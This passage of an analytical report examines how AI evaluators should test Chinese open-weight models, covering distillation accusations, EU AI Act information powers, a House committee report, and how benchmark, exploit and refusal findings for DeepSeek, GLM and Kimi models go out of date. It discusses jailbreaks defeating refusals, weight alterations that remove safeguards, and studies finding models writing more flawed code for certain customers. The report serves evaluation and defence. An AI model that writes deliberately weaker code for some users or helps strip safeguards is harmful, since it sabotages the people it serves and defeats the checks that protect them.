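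The advisory mostly presents the agencies' conclusions. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list American models and the skills taken from them, but include no account records and no figures for how much data came from each model. Some of the dates also conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but R1 had been public since January 2025. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models, but the list as written can't accurately describe how DeepSeek trained the original R1.

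Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a licence that allows almost any use. Training on that model's answers wouldn't have required a hidden account. The list therefore mixes legitimate sources with ones that Moonshot allegedly had no permission to use.

The Chinese embassy rejected the accusations as a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry, and the six companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. DeepSeek had already responded to part of the accusations during peer review of the R1 paper. It denied training R1 on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3, the model R1 was built on, had been trained on web pages containing those models' answers. V3 could therefore have picked up some of OpenAI's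 style by accident.

That admission weakens the popular argument, made by Mahmood (2026) in testimony to the House Select Committee on China, that V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT is a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled. ChatGPT's answers are common on the internet, so a model can learn the name from them even if its developer never used OpenAI's models.

The American companies have better evidence in their account records. Help Net Security lists signs such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. An outside tester can't see those records, and the weights don't contain them. The practice isn't limited to China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train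 its models.

#### What distillation would change for a tester

The accusations, even if true, don't invalidate the capability scores, because a model that learned to write exploits from Claude can still write them. But the tester can't assume that the model also learned Claude's refusals, since a developer can discard those and train only on the helpful answers.

Distillation could also bias tests in which one language model grades another, because graders sometimes give higher scores to writing that resembles their own. If GLM-5.3 learned its style of reasoning from GPT-5.5, a grader based on GPT-5.5 might score its answers too highly. The tester can check for this by having people, or a grader from another family of models, mark a sample of the answers.

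The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security reports that providers can also switch such customers to a weaker model without telling them. An evaluation can look a lot like distillation because testers send thousands of automated requests and save every answer. A university comparing a Chinese model with an American one might unknowingly receive worse answers from the American model, which would make the Chinese model look better than it is. CAISI is less exposed because it works with the American developers. Other testers can reduce this risk by telling the provider in advance and repeating some questions from an ordinary account.

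### Using European law to get information

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that can compel a foreign developer to explain how it trained a model. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. These companies must keep technical documentation of the model's training and testing to give to the authorities, provide information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

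The European Commission can ask for this documentation and other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. Its powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

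For an open-weight model, the right to ask the developer questions is more useful than the right to test, since anyone can already test the weights. But the Act exempts many open models from the duties that would help a tester most. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other businesses, though it still needs the copyright policy and the public summary.

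The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Engineers estimate that number by multiplying the weights in use for each token by the number of tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

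That is a third of the threshold. V3 came close to the leading models of its day, so the presumption can miss a very capable model whose developer trained it efficiently. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users, and GLM-5.3's hacking skill would be a reason to do so.

A developer can also lose the exemption through its licence terms. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence with such conditions doesn't count as free and open-source. A developer that starts charging its biggest users could therefore have to document its training for European officials.

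There seems to be no public record of the Commission using either power on a Chinese developer. It has had little time to do so, and it could request documents without announcing the request. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

Such a request can fail, as an earlier European case shows. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and what data it had used to train its models. DeepSeek's companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, but it didn't get the information. Even a successful request under the AI Act would mainly help the Commission, because the Act limits what officials can pass on, and CAISI and UK AISI are outside the EU.

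### The House committees' warning about hidden differences

Two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. In July, they had said that the inquiry would examine where the models came from and what data and techniques their developers used (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). But the companies they questioned, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, use Chinese models and didn't train them. These companies could explain why they chose a model and how they protected themselves, but were unlikely to know what was in its training data.

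The committees found one potential source of that information in the United States. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they raised concerns about American data-labelling companies that supply training data to Chinese developers. Congress can demand those companies' records, which would show at least part of what went into the models.

The report's fifth finding is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The public evidence for this is weak. The foreword's examples include GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits, the low cost of removing its safeguards, and break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker using a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are good reasons to worry about misuse, but ordinary tests can detect the abilities involved. The committees had classified briefings,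 so they may have stronger evidence that outsiders can't assess.

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and notes that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect. He is right that the warning, as worded, also applies to American models. The committees would need to show that Chinese models are more likely to have such problems, or that the problems would serve Beijing's interests.

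A study by the security company Hirundo offers the kind of evidence they would need. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to build the same apps, changing only who the customer was. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that 70% of the apps for an American defence contractor had security flaws, compared with 59% of those for a Chinese one. An ordinary coding test wouldn't reveal this difference, because it doesn't name a customer.

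Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gap disappeared. The altered model built working apps as often as before on ten other tasks. This suggests that the cause lay in the weights, though Hirundo could have tested that more convincingly by also making an equally large change unrelated to politics. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, so it benefits from finding a problem it can fix. Chance could easily explain an 11-point gap if the model built 50 apps for each customer, but would be unlikely to if it built 300.

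The result doesn't show that Alibaba planned any of this, as the iXBT article notes. A model that has learned to connect certain customers with hostility or controversy might write worse code for them even if nobody intended it. The security company CrowdStrike reported a similar effect in November 2025 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. DeepSeek R1 produced seriously flawed code in 19% of cases when the request contained no political trigger, and in 27% when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an unintended side effect of training than deliberate.

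Testers can look for differences like these without knowing the training data. They would send each coding task several times, changing only the customer's name or country, and compare how often the code has flaws. They should send American models the same requests, because they can't attribute the effect to Chinese models without checking whether Claude or GPT also writes weaker code for some customers. This method finds only the differences testers think to check, so a company using the model still needs protection against the rest. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models write or propose to do as untrusted, a precaution that works whether a flaw comes from sabotage or a mistake.

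## How far a finding holds for later versions

The weights a tester downloads stay the same, but the models people run under the same name often change. The developer may release a successor or give the same base model new post-training. Other people compress the weights or train them further, and hosting companies add and remove filters. To apply a published finding, a reader has to work out which of these changes separate the tested model from the one in use.

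A model's name may not show which version was tested. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* compares the model with "DeepSeek-V4 Pro-0813". The number suggests a version from 13 August 2026, since R1-0528 came out in late May 2025. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April, so its scores probably don't describe the version DeepSeek was offering four months later.

A new version doesn't remove the old one. If Z.ai published a safer version of GLM-5.3, everyone who had the original could keep using it. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of the original in a month, although that figure can include repeat downloads. UK AISI considers this permanence a benefit as well as a risk, because no provider can alter or discontinue the downloaded weights that a company builds on.

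| Change after the test | What usually carries over | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Very little | Everything |
| New post-training on the same base | General knowledge, roughly | Long tasks, hacking, refusals, hijacking |
| Compressed copy | Most capability, if a check confirms it | Long tasks and refusals |
| Copy with further training | Often most capability, depending on the training | Refusals, hijacking and any skill the training targeted |
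| Different host or filter | The model's own abilities and refusals, if the host runs it correctly | The behaviour of the whole service |

### Three DeepSeek models in 2025

CAISI published scores for three successive DeepSeek models beside those of Kimi K2 Thinking. The DeepSeek scores show which results went out of date fastest between January and August 2025. The last column compares the odds of success, calculated from CAISI's percentages.

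| Test | R1 (January) | R1-0528 (May) | V3.1 (August) | V3.1's odds divided by R1's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% | 3.6 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 3.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3% | 73.3% | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0% | 87.6% | 86.2% | 2.1 |
| CVE-Bench (attacking known flaws) | 26.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 1.6 |
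| GPQA (science) | 72.6% | 81.3% | 79.3% | 1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 1.2 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 82.7% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 1.0 |

The score for repairing software more than doubled in the seven months between R1 and V3.1, while the general-knowledge scores barely changed. Part of the difference is that R1 had little room to improve on MMLU-Pro. Comparing odds reduces this problem, since a rise from 87.5% to 93.3% doubles the odds just as a rise from 20% to 33.3% does. V3.1's odds of success were still only slightly higher than R1's on general knowledge, but more than three times as high on repairing software and solving hacking puzzles.

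This is probably because a model gets most of its general knowledge from its first stage of training and much of its skill at long tasks from post-training, which a developer can repeat more often. CVE-Bench also tests hacking but doesn't fit the pattern well. The odds rose by only 1.6 times, and nearly all of that came in the first step. A change in one hacking score is therefore a weak guide to how much another has changed.

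R1-0528 scored 19 points higher than R1 on SWE-Bench Verified, and V3.1 scored 10 points higher than R1-0528. An evaluator who skipped R1-0528 because its name suggested a minor revision would have missed the larger of the two gains.

CAISI later measured V4 Pro at 73.6% on SWE-Bench Verified and 97.1% on OTIS-AIME, although it may have changed its settings since 2025. SWE-Bench Verified still has room to show another improvement as large as the one from R1 to R1-0528, but OTIS-AIME doesn't, because only 2.9 points remain. Tests can therefore go out of date as well as scores. When a model already scores near 100%, an unchanged result is very weak evidence about whether the model has changed.

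A finding that a model can't do something may hold for only one generation. dualuse's *deepseek v4 thinks different* describes an independent researcher's tests of whether models could break into simulated targets such as an online shop and a bank. DeepSeek V3.2 made no material progress. V4 Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, worked capably on its own but never completed an exploit. V4 Pro alone didn't materially improve on what open-weight models could already do in this test, but combining it with GLM-5.1 did. Attackers can combine models this way, so testing each model separately may understate what a new release adds.

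### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. About halfway between the two, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released". The qualifier "when it was released" mattered because Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before CAISI published. The ranking was fair for June, but readers could easily have assumed it still applied in July.

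*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains how Z.ai improved the model through post-training alone. The company applied GLM-5.2's training method to a larger, more varied set of simulated workspaces, in which the model attempted tasks and earned rewards for solving them. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its engineers could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. In one task, the model had to find out why a training system had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the results were still as good.

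A separate agent graded the attempts. Z.ai accepted its verdicts only if the agent passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished one. The company deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws but, according to the article, hadn't intended the model's skill at exploiting them to grow so much.

The table gives scores from Z.ai's own page, except for GPQA-Diamond, where CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the GLM-5.3 score comes from DeepLearning.AI's article.

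| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7% | 62.5% |
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| AutomationBench (office automation) | 26.2% | 48.2% |
| ExploitBench (exploit development) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours (exploit development) | 29 of 869 tasks | 105 of 869 tasks |
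| ExploitGym, six hours (exploit development) | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks |

Scores on the science questions hardly changed between the two models, and the later model was modestly better at finding flaws. It was much better at exploiting them, completing 3.6 times as many tasks in the two-hour test. A tester who had repeated only the science questions would have concluded that the two models were nearly the same.

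The ExploitGym result depends partly on speed. Z.ai adjusted the time limits to how fast a typical host runs each model, using 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3. On slower hardware, the same weights would get less done in two hours.

#### What outside testers confirmed

CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's scores at launch. Japan's AI Safety Institute has since found a similar jump on ExploitBench. With corrected settings, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and GLM-5.3 scored 52%. Z.ai and the institute used different set-ups and got different figures, but both found that the score more than doubled.

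CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking. It put the model around four months behind the leading American systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

Anthropic counted 50 complete exploits on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, out of 410 attempts each. The difference of six could easily be due to chance. The total suggests that each model made ten attempts at each of the benchmark's 41 flaws, and ten attempts at one flaw give less information than attempts at ten different ones. The result supports the claim that the two models are about as good on this test, but it can't show that they are equal.

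Z.ai's scores make GLM-5.3 look further behind because the company compared it with the newer Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, 24 points more than GLM-5.3, and completed 247 tasks in the six-hour test. GLM-5.3 came close to the best American model of April but not to the best one available when GLM-5.3 was released.

In another Anthropic test, which Kumari describes, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in four of 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. But a model that succeeds 3% of the time would still fail all 100 tasks in about one test out of 20. GLM-5.2 might therefore have had a little of this ability, and four successes are too few to measure how much GLM-5.3 improved.

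#### The smaller version

GLM-5.3 Flash differs from GLM-5.3 in more than size. It has 320 billion weights to the larger model's 753 billion, and DeepLearning.AI's article describes it as multimodal, whereas GLM-5.3 reads and writes only text. People were using Flash on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai revealed what it was. A model can therefore have many users before any outside evaluator knows which developer made it.

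Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers gave Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw, and that the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. The published government assessments cover only the larger model, though Flash is easier to run. This success is a good reason to test Flash as well, although one case doesn't show how reliable it is.

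### Safeguards can get better or worse

Capability mostly rose from one version to the next, but safeguards followed no such trend. In September 2025, NIST named R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, although V3.1 was newer and better at most tasks. A company that upgraded from R1-0528 to V3.1 would have gotten a model that was better at programming but, on NIST's tests, less secure when used as an agent.

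Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 resisted jailbreaks far better than Kimi K2, but the later Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with nearly every harmful request under the most effective attack. Different researchers ran the tests with different attacks, so the figures don't measure how much worse the newer model was. Still, they show that K2.5's good result didn't guarantee similar results for its successors.

CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored of the Chinese models it had tested, which included R1 and V3.1. DeepSeek's May update therefore raised measured censorship as well as the programming score, and measured censorship then fell with V3.1.

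It isn't clear whether GLM-5.3 has stronger or weaker safeguards than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests, while Anthropic usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. This could mean that the safeguards got weaker, or only that Anthropic used stronger attacks. Running both sets of tests on both versions would show which explanation is right, and anyone with enough hardware could do it, since both models' weights are public.

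Before the release, Z.ai said it was adding systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to CNA. The company also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Of these protections, only the training can be included in downloaded weights, and altered copies without working refusals appeared within days of the launch. Almost from the start, therefore, any refusal rate measured for GLM-5.3 applied to only some of the copies in circulation.

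### Compressed and further-trained copies

By early September, little more than a week after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Hugging Face listed 37 compressed copies of the model and three that had been trained further. Even a well-funded institute couldn't run its full set of tests on all 40, so it has to decide how far its results for the original apply to them.

Compressing GLM-5.2 to FP8 seems to have little effect on its capability, since CAISI matched Z.ai's published scores on two tests while running the FP8 version. CAISI didn't run the FP16 version, so it couldn't compare how often the two versions refuse. Its check also doesn't cover the much smaller copies that people make for ordinary computers, which may use only four bits per weight.

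Compressing a model could change which requests it refuses, even if its exam scores stay the same. The first few words of a reply often determine whether the model refuses, and a small rounding error could change those words when a request is borderline. Compression could therefore make refusals more or less frequent. The effect could also be much larger for jailbreaks than for direct requests, because a jailbreak works by pushing the model closer to the point between refusing and complying.

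A tester could measure this by sending the same requests to the original and the copy, but would need more than the 30 that CAISI used for hacking. Suppose that the original complies with 10% of requests and the copy with 20%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of requests that each model must receive for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

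The number 7.84 comes from the 80% target and the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Giving both models the same requests would reduce the total somewhat. With only 30 requests per model, a tester would usually not notice if compression had doubled the model's compliance.

Altering a model's weights can remove nearly all of its refusals and leave its general ability mostly intact, as OpenAI and Anthropic found with their refusal-removed copies. A capability finding for the original model is therefore a reasonable first estimate of what a refusal-removed copy can do, but the original's refusal rate is useless for predicting how often the copy will refuse. Training that teaches the model a new skill can also make the capability finding out of date.

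The same caution applies to ordinary commercial changes. A company that trains a Chinese model on its own customer-service records may accidentally weaken the model's refusals, and CAISI's results don't show whether it has. The company can find out by testing the model after training.

### Which findings last

Suppose that C is the most a fixed set of weights can do with the best possible prompts, tools and effort, and S(t) is the best genuine result that anyone has obtained by time t. Then:

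S(today) ≤ S(next year) ≤ C

Once a snapshot of a model has demonstrated an ability, that result remains a minimum for the snapshot, even if people later find better methods. A failure shows only that nobody has succeeded yet, and it can quickly be out of date. For example, the score Japan's institute gave GLM-5.3 rose from 0.61 to 8.34 without any change to the weights.

A successful test shows a minimum level of ability only if the model didn't remember the answer or get lucky. That minimum may not hold for the next version, although none of the eight scores in CAISI's DeepSeek table fell by more than about half a point between R1 and V3.1. A model can also become less dangerous without losing any ability, because an exploit for an old flaw becomes less useful as people install the patch.

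A jailbreak that works on downloaded weights will keep working on that snapshot whatever the developer does later, but a finding that the model rarely complies with harmful requests holds only until someone finds a better attack.

| Finding | Later, for the same weights | For the next version |
|---|---|---|
| The model completed an attack | Still true | Probably true, but needs a check |
| The model failed to complete an attack | May expire when someone improves the method | May expire on the day of release |
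| A jailbreak worked | Still true, unless a host adds a filter | Unknown |
| The model refused, or resisted hijacking | May expire with the next new attack | Unknown |
| The model matched a certain closed model | Still true for the tests used | Usually out of date |
| The model was the best open-weight one | True only of the date given | Out of date if the new version is better |
| A task cost a certain amount | Changes with prices | Changes with prices and the length of answers |

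The costs of the two GLM models illustrate the last row. In Artificial Analysis's tests, GLM-5.3 scored seven points more than GLM-5.2 on the general intelligence index, but the average cost of a task rose from $0.44 to $0.68. A company that had chosen GLM-5.2 for its price would have needed to redo the calculation before upgrading.

#### The lag in months

A model's lag is measured at its release, and its abilities become more dated the longer it stays in use. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking when it came out, so someone still using it in October, four months later, had the hacking ability of a model about eight months old.

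CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 also lagged by about four months, although the model was far better at writing exploits. The lag stayed the same because American models had improved too. For network defenders, the most important change was that attackers could now download a much more capable model than in June, which the lag didn't reflect.

UK AISI had warned that the gap it measured didn't predict how the next open-weight models would perform. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to it on Anthropic's exploit test. A forecast that assumed the earlier lag would continue would have been roughly right.

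One correct guess doesn't make the lag a reliable forecast. Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, and Help Net Security reports that Irregular had first seen similar progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released eight months earlier. Results on one exploit benchmark also don't show that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at long attacks on whole networks. The next gap could be shorter if developers keep scaling up post-training, or longer if the newest abilities of American models depend on something Chinese developers can't easily reproduce.

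Defenders can use the lag most safely by starting to prepare when the closed model appears. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The defenders had between four and five months before GLM-5.3's weights became public. If they had planned for ten months, the top of AISI's 2025 range, they would have had less than half the time they expected.

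### When to test again

UK AISI says that it will keep testing leading open-weight models, and that it chose GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because each was a candidate to lead in hacking when it was released. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a similar rule for when to retest a model. CNAS's proposal for assessments within 72 hours includes "significant upgrades", but evaluators can't know whether an upgrade is significant without testing it. The triggers in the table are inferences from the cases in this section.

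| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes new weights, even under almost the same name | The short suite below |
| The developer reports a large gain in a dangerous skill | The full tests for that skill, as soon as the weights are available |
| A smaller version appears that many more people can run | Exploit and safeguard tests |
| A compressed or altered copy becomes popular | Refusals on that copy, with a few capability tests to check for damage |
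| Someone publishes a much better scaffold or jailbreak | The tests that the old version failed or resisted |
| A company changes its host, filters or tools | Refusal and hijacking tests on the complete product |

Developers' own reports are useful warnings when they exist. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's exploit scores two weeks before releasing the weights, which gave institutes time to prepare. But it had reported no hacking results for GLM-5.2, so an institute that relied on such warnings would not have tested what CAISI then found to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking.

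A short suite should concentrate on what changes fastest. For GLM-5.3 or its successor, that would mean exploit development, private software tasks and at least one long attack on a simulated network. It would also include direct malicious requests, the best-known jailbreaks, hidden instructions in emails and documents, and political questions in Chinese and English. Irregular's results are a reason to add a few tasks that test whether the model obeys explicit restrictions. General knowledge and competition mathematics can wait for the full evaluation, except for a few questions to check the set-up.

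The suite needs enough tasks to detect changes between versions. By the same formula as before, detecting the 19-point rise from R1 to R1-0528 on SWE-Bench Verified with 80% probability would take about 90 tasks per model, and detecting the 10-point rise from R1-0528 to V3.1 would take about 370. A suite of 50 tasks would detect only very large jumps, such as the one in GLM-5.3's exploit score.

The tester should also rerun the old version alongside the new one, on the same servers with the same settings. CAISI did this with R1 and R1-0528 for its political questions. GLM-5.2 has five published ExploitBench scores, ranging from 17.5% to 24.4%, so comparing a new result with the wrong old score could distort the measured change by almost seven points. A tester can rerun an open-weight model later by keeping its files and a record of every setting, but can rerun a closed model only while the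 developer keeps it available.

If the short suite shows a clear change, the institute can run its full tests on the new version. If it shows none, the older report is still a reasonable guide to capability, as long as the suite was large enough to detect a change. In either case, the institute needs to search again for attacks on the safeguards, because attacks that failed on the old version may succeed on the new one.
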